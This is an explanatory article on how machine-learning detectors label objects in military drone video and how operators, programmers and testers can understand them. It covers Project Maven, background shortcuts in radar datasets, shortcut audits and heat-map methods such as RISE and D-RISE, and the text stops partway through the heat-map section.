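# Can operators and programmers understand the machine-learning systems that analyse military video?

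## How software labels objects in drone video, and who needs to understand it

Military drones record far more video than people can watch, so armed forces use software to mark the vehicles, people and weapons in it. The software runs either live, while the aircraft is overhead, or later, when analysts search stored footage. Continuous video from a drone or other aircraft is usually called full-motion video. The software relies on a recognition model, a neural network that programmers train on labelled images until its output matches what the images show. A recognition model that also marks where each object is, usually with a box, is called a detector. A detector learns from the labelled images how to tell a truck from a shed. Because nobody writes down rules for it to follow, both its programmers and its users can have trouble explaining what it does.

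### Maven

The best-known effort of this kind is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017 to detect, tag and track objects in surveillance footage. In a demonstration covered by DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), Cameron Stanley, a former project lead who now heads the Pentagon's AI office, said the original aim was for software to point people to what deserves a look, because people who stare at a screen for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles maps and imagery for the military, took over the image work in January 2023. The agency's deputy director told Congress in *National Security Space Programs* (Markham, 2026) that NGA Maven had produced millions of detections and had over 30,000 active users.

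The name Maven now covers much more than video. Maven Smart System (MSS), a platform built by the data company Palantir, takes in Maven's detections along with many other feeds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and that MSS has since gained large language models that answer analysts' questions in ordinary English. A senior Pentagon official said that MSS had grown from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A March 2026 memo ordered that responsibility for running MSS move from NGA, which had been producing the vision models, to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which the Pentagon has since renamed the Super Intelligence Office. The name of the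 MSS programme's director there is not public, and Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm one in late November (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

### From camera to screen

Most military detectors go through the same steps, starting with labelling. People look through stored frames, draw a box round each object and pick a name for it from a fixed list. By December 2017, labellers had done this for about 150,000 images for Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated overview, links to a report of a planned labelling purchase worth more than $700 million. A detector can only use the names on its list, so one without "ambulance" will mark an ambulance as a truck or a van, or leave it unmarked. Labellers also make mistakes and disagree about blurred shapes 20 pixels long,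 and training fits the model to their judgements, including the mistaken ones.

Training adjusts the weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. A common detector has anywhere from a few million to a few hundred million of them. At the start they are random, or come from a network that someone has already trained on other pictures. The training program feeds in images, compares the boxes and names that come out with the ones the labellers gave, and works out a single number for the error, L, which grows when a box sits in the wrong place or carries the wrong name. For each weight w it then computes how L would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a little the other way:

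new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η, the step size, is a small number that the programmer picks. If a weight is 0.310, the slope ∂L/∂w is 2 and the step size is 0.001, the weight becomes 0.308. The program updates every weight at once in this way, then repeats the process with new batches of images for many thousands of rounds, without anyone choosing the individual values.

After training the weights stay fixed. A colour frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels reaches the detector as about 6.2 million numbers, three per pixel, minus whatever detail video compression discarded on the way from the aircraft. Layer after layer of multiplication and addition turns these into thousands of candidate boxes, each with four numbers for its position and size and a score between 0 and 1 for each name on the list. A clean-up step deletes candidates that largely overlap a higher-scoring box of the same name. The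 software then drops every box with a score below a set threshold. The operator, meaning the analyst or crew member who sees the output and acts on it, gets what is left: a box, a label such as "truck", and in some systems the confidence score, say 0.83. (That figure does not by itself mean that 83 in 100 such boxes are right.)

The detector usually handles each frame separately, perhaps thirty times a second, and its results vary from one frame to the next. A truck may score 0.83 in one frame, 0.41 in the next and 0.79 in the one after. A second program, the tracker, links the boxes across frames. It predicts from past motion where each box should be in the new frame and measures how well a new box fits the prediction, often as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the fit is good enough, the new box gets the old one's identity number. If no new box fits,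 many trackers still keep the track going for some frames. A box may therefore stay on the screen during frames in which the detector found nothing, and a wrong label can last longer than the frame that caused it.

According to CSIS, MSS puts yellow boxes around objects it detects in live drone or satellite video, and users can check the labels. A detection can then go into a targeting workflow, where the user compares available aircraft and weapons. It can also become one of thousands that a language model searches for patterns over time. Someone reading the results at that stage may be several steps removed from the original video.

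### Why there is no rule for "truck"

An older kind of program might contain a rule that any shape between 5 and 12 metres long, with straight parallel sides and a cab at one end, is a truck. The rule would work badly, but anyone reading the code could find it, see why it labels a shipping container on a short trailer as a truck, and lower the maximum length from 12 metres to 10.

No line in a detector's code describes a truck. The code takes a patch of 3 by 3 pixels with three colour values each, multiplies the 27 numbers by 27 weights, adds up the results and one further weight, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and passes it on. The same code would find tumours or tennis balls if its weights came from different training images. Everything specific to trucks is in the weights, spread across many of them. Early layers typically respond to edges and contrasts that trucks share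 with roofs and shadows. Later layers combine hundreds of those responses at a time, and a single weight can affect the scores for truck, car and person together.

A programmer can save every multiplication for one frame and follow the whole path from the pixels to the 0.83. So the common claim that even programmers cannot know why a model did what it did is wrong if taken literally. Kovite (2019) opens *I, Black Box* with a statement of that kind, and *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) adds that tracing how an input leads to an output "can be functionally impossible". The saved record is hard to use because it runs to billions of operations, and none of them is labelled with a reason such as "because it has a cab". I think *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) describes the problem more accurately. It counts a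 printout of all the weights and intermediate results as an explanation from inside the system, but says that for anything beyond a trivial problem the printout is too long and obscure to be useful. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out that developers usually have access to the learned values and are still often the first to ask for further explanation.

Models made of readable rules can also be hard to understand. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests, that has to learn on which side of the line y = x a point falls. A person can state the answer in one sentence. The tree tests one coordinate at a time, so it needs many if-then rules, and a reader learns no more from these rules than from a network's weights. The programmer still lacks a description that is both short and true, and there may not be one for "truck, seen through haze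 from 4,000 metres".

The programmer still knows which images went into training, which errors the training penalised, and how the layers connect. They can also change a frame, for instance by painting out the road, and run the software on it again to see whether it still draws the box.

### Counting right and wrong

People can count a detector's errors without knowing how it works internally. Suppose 20 trucks drive through a piece of test footage and the detector draws 25 boxes labelled "truck". Someone checks the boxes by hand and finds that 16 mark 16 different trucks. The other 9 are false alarms, marking things such as a shed roof, a bus and some stacked barrels. The 4 trucks that the detector did not box are misses. Precision, the share of detections that are right, is 16/25, or 0.64. Recall, the share of real objects that the detector found, is 16/20, or 0.80.

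An operator can see a false alarm on the screen, look at the mislabelled shed and dismiss it, but no box marks an object the software has missed. A unit can therefore estimate precision from its own work by counting the boxes it rejects. To estimate recall, somebody has to watch the footage in full, which is the labour the software is meant to save.

Precision also depends on the scene. Over an empty road with the same sheds and barrels, the detector might put up the same 9 false boxes and no true ones. Its precision would be zero, even though the detector and the look of the images had not changed. Distribution shift is a different problem, in which the images in use differ from the training images and the detector may get worse as a result. For example, a detector trained on footage from a dry summer might, over snow, find only 9 of 20 trucks and put another 9 boxes on rocks and drifts.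 Precision would fall to 0.50 and recall to 0.45, but the scores beside the boxes might look the same as before.

Official accounts of Maven's performance are hard to translate into these terms. Markham told Congress that, according to the commands' own reports, NGA Maven had cut the time to detect objects of interest by as much as 80 percent in some cases, which is a measure of speed. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency lists models that "meet or exceed human" performance among the objectives Maven has helped with, but does not give precision, recall or test conditions.

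### Four things "understanding" can mean

Someone who claims to understand a detector may mean that they know which cue it uses, such as the shadow beside a vehicle it labels "truck". They may also mean that they know why it drew a particular box in a particular frame, or that they can predict where it will fail. Or they may mean that they know what to do with the output, such as whether to look again, ask for another sensor, pass the detection on or ignore it.

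A person can have one of these without the others. A tester who has counted the detector's misses on winter footage can predict that it will miss half the trucks in snow without knowing why. Someone who knows that the model uses shadows can guess that it will do badly under cloud, but not how badly. An operator can correctly explain a single box (the model responded to a long warm rectangle) and still not know whether a truck is there, since a bus also appears as a long warm rectangle.

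*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the best-known treatment of the subject for military systems, uses a coarser division into predictability and understandability. A system should do what people expect of it, for reasons they can understand. The report considers both qualities before, during and after a system's use, discusses what level of each is appropriate in a given case, and calls for standard measures to grade them. Those measures would require agreement on what the two terms mean, but UNIDIR's press release for the report, *Mystery Machines* (2020), acknowledged "significant ambiguity" about both. Predicting failure falls under predictability, while cues and reasons fall under understandability. Knowing what to do with an output doesn't fit very well under either, because it depends as much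 on the operator's orders and other sensors as on the model.

Sheh and Monteath divide the reasons more finely. They use "justification" for explaining a specific decision or group of decisions, and "teaching" for explaining how the model behaves more generally, such as how much an attribute would have to change to alter the decision. They also separate knowing which attributes mattered from knowing how the model used them. A heat map, which marks the parts of an image on which an output depended, gives only the former. It can show that a shadow mattered, but not how the model used it. An explanation that goes back to the training data is deeper still. Their example is an autonomous military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which features of the turtle were responsible, and also what in the training led to the error, because that may suggest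 where else the system will make the same mistake.

Finally, Sheh and Monteath distinguish explanations by their source. Some draw on the process that produced the decision. Others, "post-hoc rationalisations", come from an outside observer or a second program that fits a story to the inputs and outputs. That story may fit those cases but fail on others, and in general only more probing will show where. The user may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have. The distinction still applies, but Sheh and Monteath's remark that most explanation methods were post-hoc describes an older state of the field, since their newest references date from 2018.

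### Who needs which

| | Which cue the model uses | Why it gave this output | Where it will fail | What to do with the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | As a short list of known confusions | When the reason can be checked against the video | Yes, in terms of light, height and terrain | Yes, on every detection |
| Programmer | Yes, in order to repair it | Yes, for errors | Yes | Enough to know which errors cost most |
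| Tester | As a guide to what to test | Seldom | Yes, with numbers | Enough to test the use that is planned |
| Commander | Rarely | When reviewing a disputed case | Yes, as limits on use | Yes, as rules for others to follow |

The programmer, here anyone who builds, trains or adapts the model, is the only person in the table who can change a model that relies on a bad cue. If the model relies on shadows, it needs more training footage from overcast days. Without some account of the cause, the programmer has to guess which images to add, and *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists this difficulty in diagnosing failures as one of the drawbacks of opacity. The tester, who measures the model independently of its builders, can learn a lot just by counting the model's errors. But the *Framework* also notes that nobody can test every condition, and the tester can use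 a suspected cue to choose which conditions to try next.

What the operator needs is more debatable. According to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, leaders and operators need to know why a system produced a recommendation, especially when the stakes are high. This can help, because an operator who is told that the system responded to a gun barrel can look for one in the video. But the explanation has to give the model's real reason. Sheh and Monteath accept a service robot giving its user a plausible explanation rather than a true one. For an operator judging whether a vehicle is armed, a plausible but untrue explanation could well be worse than none, since it adds confidence but no evidence. On an ordinary shift, it is more useful to know how often the system's boxes tend to be wrong in the current light and terrain, and what else is available to check them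 with.

Commanders mostly don't need to know how the software uses details such as shadows. They need someone to turn the test results into limits on its use, such as not using it over snow without a second sensor. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) objects that opaque systems always remain somewhat unpredictable, so nobody can use them with complete confidence, and that uncertainty about how a weapon functions can affect which uses are permissible. Testing reduces that uncertainty mainly for the conditions tested. It is unsettled whether this is enough to satisfy the law. The first of ten questions in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), which followed a US Cyber Command legal conference, is whether an AI process can count as discriminating, in the legal sense of telling military targets from civilians, if nobody can explain its outcome.

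## Finding out whether a model recognises the target or its background

According to a story that has circulated for more than thirty years, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network sorted its photographs perfectly, including some not used in training, but then did no better than chance on a new set. Somebody eventually noticed that the pictures with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. In other versions, it learned to recognise the time of day or a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed.

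The experiment probably never took place. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected versions of the story going back to 1992 but could not trace any of them to an actual test. The versions differ on the decade, the country, whose tanks they were and which weather went with the tanks. For *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman had already looked for a source and found a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus that calls the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus left that word out of a nearly identical passage in a book published the same year.

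The most likely origin is a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email that Branwen quotes, Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that could find tanks in pictures. Fredkin said at the talk that the picture with tanks obviously came from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one, so the network might only be telling bright from dim. Nobody seems to have checked. Branwen reasonably guesses that the talk was about work that Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall did on aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Their method discarded absolute brightness at one step, so the objection may not have applied to it. The Army agency that paid for the project classified the final reports, which would have made a public rebuttal difficult.

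Intelligence agencies were in fact testing neural networks on photographs at the time. In *Undercover Algorithm*, O'Connor (2023) uses declassified records to reconstruct a project at the National Photographic Interpretation Center, which grew out of a CIA division and analysed film from spy planes and satellites. Between 1963 and 1966 the centre tried to turn the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network, into a tool for its interpreters. The interpreters were working enormous amounts of overtime, and the research manager, John Cain, wanted a machine to take over the film on which nothing had changed. The Perceptron's hardware had a 20 by 20 grid of light sensors. In June 1963 Cain's staff recorded as a weakness that someone first had to bring each image to a standard scale and orientation. A new contract in January 1966 did not include the Perceptron. O'Connor does not describe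 any case in which the network relied on the weather in the photographs.

### Ten vehicles and the grass around them

MSTAR, a collection of radar images, is a documented case of the problem in the legend. Sandia National Laboratory gathered it in the 1990s with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a still image from echoes received while the aircraft moves. It covers ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry carrier and a bulldozer. In the standard test, models train on images taken with the radar pointed 17° below the horizontal, then name the vehicles in images taken at 15°. Models have scored about 99% on this test for years.

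Each image shows a vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding grassland, which radar engineers call clutter. In MSTAR, the clutter differs slightly from one vehicle type to the next, and the differences are the same in the training and test images. This background correlation means that the grass carries information about the vehicle, which it should not. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, mention the height, density and water content of the vegetation as possible reasons for the differences. Shaya (2026) reports in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that the details of the collection that might establish the cause are not public.

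A shortcut is a cue that accompanies the right label in the training images but isn't part of the object. Ordinary testing doesn't expose a model that relies on background grass, because the test images contain the same grass. Radar researchers warned about this shortcut as early as 2004. Shortcuts are also easy to create by accident. Thomas Dietterich, whose account Branwen reproduces, once had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and the resulting classifier turned out to rely on the bubbles.

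### Dividing the credit between vehicle, grass and shadow

Li and colleagues measured how much eight models relied on the target, clutter and shadow in an image. They separated these regions in every image using outlines computed from 3D models of the vehicles. Then they replaced some regions with faint noise and recorded each model's score for the correct vehicle.

Blanking one region at a time doesn't give a unique answer, because a region's effect on the score depends on which other regions are visible. Suppose a model's score is 0 when the target, clutter and shadow are all blank, 4 with only the target visible, 3 with only the clutter and 1 with only the shadow. The score is 9 with target and clutter, 5 with target and shadow, 4 with clutter and shadow, and 10 with the full image. Removing the clutter from the full image lowers the score by 5, but adding it to a blank image raises the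 score by only 3.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. For region i out of n regions it is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of regions that leaves out i, including the empty set, |S| is the number of regions in it, and v(S) is the score when only those regions are visible. The last bracket is what region i adds to the regions already there. The fraction in front weights each case so that the result equals the average over every order in which the regions could appear. With three regions there are six orders:

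| Order of appearance | Target adds | Clutter adds | Shadow adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target, clutter, shadow | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Target, shadow, clutter | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Clutter, target, shadow | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Clutter, shadow, target | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Shadow, target, clutter | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Shadow, clutter, target | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The averages add up to the full score of 10, so the target gets 50% of the credit, the clutter 40% and the shadow 10%. Target and clutter together score 2 points more than the sum of their separate scores, and the rule splits those 2 points equally between them. In seven of the eight models that Li and colleagues studied, target and clutter had a stronger joint effect than any other pair of regions.

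Their results on MSTAR, in order of model size, were:

| Model | Weights (millions) | Test accuracy | Target's share | Clutter's share | Shadow's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-ConvNet | 0.30 | 95.70% | 44.52% | 35.91% | 19.57% |
| AM-CNN | 2.60 | 97.17% | 53.23% | 27.08% | 19.69% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.02 | 92.83% | 40.79% | 31.03% | 28.18% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.53 | 93.06% | 38.16% | 33.29% | 28.55% |
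| MVGGNet | 16.81 | 95.83% | 33.02% | 34.21% | 32.77% |
| ResNet34 | 21.29 | 95.81% | 34.53% | 39.39% | 26.08% |
| ResNet50 | 23.53 | 98.00% | 36.46% | 37.80% | 25.74% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 27.83 | 98.19% | 27.35% | 49.69% | 22.96% |

ConvNeXtTiny had the best test accuracy but relied least on the vehicle. AM-CNN scored one percentage point lower and relied almost twice as much on the vehicle, so choosing between the two by test accuracy would have meant picking the model that depended more on the grass.

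In the four largest models, the clutter's share exceeds the target's. Size may not be the reason, because these four were also first trained on ordinary photographs and the smaller ones were not. But Li and colleagues found that for ConvNeXtTiny, this earlier training reduced the reliance on clutter and raised test accuracy from 55% to 98%.

The 49.69% is the clutter's share of all contributions to the score, measured by size regardless of sign, because a region can also lower the score. It does not mean that the model recognised half the vehicles by their background. For the four vehicle types that stood out least from their surroundings, A-ConvNet's target region had a negative value, so on average the vehicle's own pixels made the right answer less likely. The shares also depend on the noise used as filler and on the outlines, which do not match the radar images exactly, so some of the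 vehicle's echo probably counts as clutter.

A cruder experiment by Shaya avoids the problem with outlines. Shaya blanked the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, leaving only a border of ground 16 pixels wide and no vehicle. A network trained and tested on these borders still identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

### From radar stills to drone video

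The percentages above don't measure how much a drone-video detector relies on background. MSTAR's images are stills with the vehicle in the middle, but a detector working on full-motion video has to find the vehicle first, and the background changes when a truck drives from a road into a field. Video also records colour or heat, while MSTAR's radar images show a grainy pattern of echoes.

The same problem can arise without radar, in any footage where certain objects and certain surroundings appear together, and military video can be worse than MSTAR in this respect. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) describes a public set of infrared videos of military vehicles, recorded in 2006, in which the backgrounds are stationary and similar and successive frames are almost identical. A thousand frames of one parked tank therefore provide little more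 information than a single frame. If a programmer splits such frames at random into a training set and a test set, near copies appear in both, and the test mostly measures how well the model has memorised the training frames.

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) directly tested whether models recognise a person's action or the background, using video filmed at ground level. In each clip, a person performed one action in front of the background of another, such as eating ice cream on a basketball court. A standard video classifier named the person's action in 11.7% of clips and the action that matched the background in 26.2%. Larger general-purpose models did better but still made this mistake. The biggest, given five answers to choose from, chose the person's action 45.7% of the time and the action that matched the background 48.4% of the time.

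More frames per clip raised the share of correct answers and lowered the share that followed the background. A bigger model raised the share of correct answers but did not lower the share that followed the background. Movement therefore seems to help, but a detector that handles each frame separately cannot use it. It is also unclear how much aerial models in general use movement. *The Gap Is in the Geometry* (2026), a review of ten years of research on aerial video, concludes that existing benchmarks cannot yet show whether answering their questions requires video.

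### An audit for shortcuts

An audit starts with a list of cues other than the target that the model might be relying on. The programmer can compile most of this list from the records of the training footage before anyone runs the model, by tabulating each label against place, date, hour, camera, height and viewing angle and looking for labels that nearly always occur with one value. If 900 of 1,000 clips of rocket launchers come from the same dry valley, the programmer adds dry ground to the list. The list also includes marks that the equipment adds to the picture. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), which deals with cameras used to detect drones, warns that the text and symbols a camera display lays over the picture can become misleading cues.

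A programmer can quickly test whether the backgrounds predict the labels by training a small classifier on patches cut from around the objects. If it beats guessing, the real model could learn to rely on the background. Backgrounds that predict the labels are common outside military data too. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026), patches that were mostly background were enough to beat guessing in six of eight agricultural image sets.

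A model can also rely on viewing angle, which isn't part of the background. Shaya trained networks on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types taken at a shallow angle of 15°. Adding training images taken at 60° for 30 of the types reduced the networks' accuracy on the other ten types at 60° from 22.4% to 9.0%. The networks trained with the added images assigned 89.5% of the test images of those ten types to one of the 30, apparently because they had learned to associate a steep view with that group. A similar problem could arise in a video collection if crews had filmed some vehicles only from high above and others from every angle.

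Next, the tester removes the target. For a detector, this can mean painting the trucks out of test frames, running the detector again and counting the "truck" boxes that remain on empty road. In *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on models that grade damage to buildings after disasters. They erased a building, filled the gap with plausible ground and left its damaged neighbours in place. Depending on the model, 56–89% of the empty sites still got a damage grade.

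Blanking parts of an image has a drawback because the model saw nothing like the blanks in training. In an earlier MSTAR study by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they removed the background clutter, and to 27% when they removed the target. The fall to 33% may mean that the classifier relied on the background, or it may be partly an effect of the unfamiliar blanks. Shaya avoided this problem by training new networks on images with the same blanks, and the ones that saw only the vehicle and a little ground reached 98.5%. Training a new network shows what information the images contain, but the tester also wants to know how the existing model uses that information, so both tests are worth running. The blanked area should be the same size in every image, because a hole cut to a tank's outline still shows the tank's shape.

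A more natural-looking test keeps the target and changes what is around it. Guo and colleagues took 500 damaged buildings whose neighbours were mostly damaged too, and pasted them, pixels unchanged, onto vacant ground among intact houses. The seven models they tested this way still called them damaged in only 11–23% of cases. In the opposite direction, 73–87% of intact buildings became "damaged" once they stood among ruins. (These figures leave out floods.)

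Pasting may have degraded the images, but it was not the main cause of the models' errors. Guo and colleagues trained another model on tight crops that showed the building and almost nothing else, and it gave the right answer for at least 90% of the same pasted buildings. The pasted buildings therefore still contained enough information for the right answer in most cases, but the other models relied more on the surrounding street.

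It is sometimes reasonable for a model to use the surroundings. The damage scale in that study grades flood damage by the water around a building, so the surroundings are part of the definition. Guns often sit in dug-out positions, and analysts use that clue too. But this means the operator and the model may be relying on the same clue. If both take a vehicle for a launcher because of where it is parked, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

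Finally, the tester runs the model on footage from another place, and the earlier steps help to explain the result. Shaya did this with ATRNet-STAR, a newer radar collection of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained networks on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on the factory, urban and woodland scenes.

| What the network saw | Accuracy, familiar scenes | Accuracy, new scenes |
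| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and a little ground | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, the networks did 8 points better without the outer background than with it, so the background was reducing their accuracy. But that is a small part of a 74-point drop. Even without the outer background, the networks lost most of their accuracy, so a programmer who removed the shortcut would still have a model that failed in new places. The 8 points may understate the background's effect, because the square around each vehicle was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle's box only 45, so about two thirds of the "vehicle" image was still ground.

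A tester without access to the model's weights can still paint targets out of the footage, paste them into other scenes and film in a new place. It is harder for an outside tester to list the background features the model might be relying on, because that requires records of the training footage, which perhaps only the programmer has.

### Weakening a shortcut

Once the audit has found a shortcut, the programmer can try to make the cue useless. Li and colleagues did this with the brightness of the clutter. In MSTAR the ratio between the target's average brightness and the clutter's differs by vehicle type, in nearly the same way in the training and test images. In decibels it is

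SCR = 20 log₁₀ (average target brightness / average clutter brightness)

For each image they drew a new ratio, SCR′, at random between 11 and 14 decibels, and multiplied every clutter pixel by

α = 10^((SCR − SCR′)/20)

For an image whose ratio is changed from 18 to 12, α is 10^0.3, or about 2, so the grass becomes about twice as bright. After this treatment, the ratio no longer depends on vehicle type. The clutter's share of the credit fell, which confirms that the models had been using brightness.

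It did not fall to zero, because multiplying the pixel values leaves the texture of the grass intact. Three neighbouring pixels with values of 10, 30 and 20 become 20, 60 and 40, and the middle one is still three times as bright as the one on its left. The pattern of light and dark spots also differs between vehicle types, and the models with the most weights kept using it. If a programmer removes one cue, the model may use the next easiest one instead.

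*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) points out that removing the background altogether can lose some of the target's details. With the video classifier, Zhou and colleagues found that showing only the person reduced the errors that followed the background from 23.4% to 2.1%, but accuracy on ordinary clips fell from 49.9% to 23.5%.

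Another option is to swap backgrounds during training, so that each object appears in front of many of them. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) automated this in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. A person marks the object in a few hundred images, a small network learns from these to separate object and background in the rest, and a program fills the holes left by the objects and pastes the objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds. They tested the method on artificial pictures of four kinds of vehicle in four settings, paired differently in training and testing. Accuracy on the worst combination of vehicle and setting rose from 9.5% with ordinary training to 87.2% with swapping. In a similar test on photographs of birds, filling the holes with plain average colour worked almost as well as using a generative model.

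That gain is very large, but the pictures were built to contain exactly one shortcut. Real footage is messier, and a model can also learn to recognise the pasting. Guo and colleagues tested a damage model that earlier researchers had retrained on composite images, each with a single damaged building pasted into an intact scene. It found 88% of the damaged buildings in new, similar composites, but was no better on real buildings that differed from their neighbours. So if the programmer has trained the model with swapped backgrounds, the tester needs some real footage of targets in unusual places, such as military trucks in a supermarket car park.

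Guo and colleagues' remedy leaves the existing model unchanged and adds two networks. One takes only the building as input, and the other trains on images with swapped neighbourhoods. Together they reduced the number of intact buildings whose label changed to "damaged" when placed among ruins by 40–69%, so the system still relies a good deal on a building's surroundings.

### Whether the danger is exaggerated

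Branwen accepts that biased image collections cause failures, but argues that the tank story exaggerates how common and serious they are. Programmers now standardise brightness and train on shifted, flipped and recoloured copies of each image. They usually start from a network already trained on a million varied photographs, which is less likely to rely on crude cues. Diagnostics such as heat maps would reveal the problem, and a network that only measured brightness could not locate the tank in the picture. Branwen cites a demonstration in which covering the sky in a picture of a tank did not affect a modern classifier's result, but covering the treads did. If such failures were common in deployed systems, people would cite real examples instead of a legend.

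Much of this is right about brightness, but it has not held up well as a general reassurance. Shaya's networks had most of these protections. They started from weights trained on photographs, and the images had standardised contrast and included flipped and shifted copies. The background still improved their accuracy in familiar scenes and reduced it in new ones. More relevant pretraining did not help either. SARATR-X, which was pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, was 4 to 6 points more accurate than the photograph-trained network when the vehicle was missing, and practically equal on whole images from familiar scenes.

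A model that is given an object's location may still rely on the background to classify it. Two of the damage models that Guo and colleagues examined receive the outline of each building as an input. On buildings that differed from their neighbours, these two did only slightly better than the models without outlines.

Branwen also expects the problem to be self-limiting, because a system's mistakes become new training examples. This works only for mistakes that somebody notices, and most missed objects go unnoticed. After a flight, there may also be no way to find out what a distant vehicle really was.

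It is harder to name deployed systems that failed in this way, because none of these studies examined a military detector in service. Little has been published about Maven's accuracy, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence for either side. Such failures may also be hard to spot because they can be partial. The network in the legend fell to chance as soon as the weather changed, but in new scenes Shaya's networks still picked the right vehicle out of 40 about nine times as often as guessing would.

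## Making heat maps of what a detection depends on, and testing the maps

A programmer can make a heat map without first listing suspected cues, as an audit for shortcuts requires. The programmer picks one detection box, and a program colours each part of the frame by how much the box seems to depend on it, usually from blue for a little to red for a lot. Most programs estimate this either by hiding parts of the image and rerunning the detector, or by working backwards through the network's weights. They always produce a map, and it can look convincing even when it is wrong.

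### Hiding parts of the image

The method of Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hides random parts of an image thousands of times. Each pattern of hidden and visible parts is a mask. The program records the model's score for the label under each mask, and a pixel's importance is the average score over the masks that left it visible:

importance of pixel λ ≈ Σ score(i) × M(i, λ) / (N × p)

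Here N is the number of masks, p is the chance that a mask leaves a given pixel visible, and M(i, λ) is 1 if mask i leaves pixel λ visible and 0 if the mask hides it.

Suppose a frame has just four cells, containing a truck, its shadow, some road and some field. There are six ways to leave two cells visible:

| Visible cells | Score for "truck" |
| --- | --- |
| Field and road | 0.05 |
| Field and truck | 0.50 |
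| Field and shadow | 0.20 |
| Road and truck | 0.65 |
| Road and shadow | 0.35 |
| Truck and shadow | 0.95 |

The truck cell is visible in three of these, so its importance is (0.50 + 0.65 + 0.95) / 3, or 0.70. The shadow gets 0.50, the road 0.35 and the field 0.25. The field gets 0.25 because it shares some of its masks with the truck and the shadow, not because the detector needs it. The scores matter only in comparison with each other and with the average over all six masks, 0.45. The shadow is a little above that average, so a programmer might want to test the detector on an overcast day.

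A real grid is much finer. One with 16 by 16 cells has far too many possible masks to run them all, so the program takes a random sample, and a small sample can give misleading scores. In the example above, if the program had run only the masks showing field and truck, road and shadow, and truck and shadow, the field would have scored 0.50 and the road 0.35. Their order would have reversed because the field's only appearance happened to be with the truck.

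Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial*, a guide to one of the defence tools described below, says a reasonable map needs at least 1,000. In its example maps of the same person, the one made with 200 masks is visibly noisier than the one made with 1,000. Small boxes in large images need even more masks, which is a problem for drone video because most objects in it are small.

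A detector needs a further step because it has no single score to average. When part of the frame disappears, it may move the box, change the label or drop the box altogether. D-RISE, which Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, developed for this purpose, measures how well the original detection survives. For each candidate box in the masked frame it multiplies three numbers:

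- the overlap with the original box, measured as many trackers measure it
- the similarity of the two boxes' scores across all the labels
- the score for there being any object in the box, if the detector produces one

An overlap of 0.8, a similarity of 0.9 and an object score of 0.5 give a product of 0.36. The highest product among the candidates becomes that mask's weight. Because the numbers are multiplied, a box in the right place with the wrong label has a low product.

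With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, on a graphics card that is now several generations old. One run produces heat maps for every box in the image.

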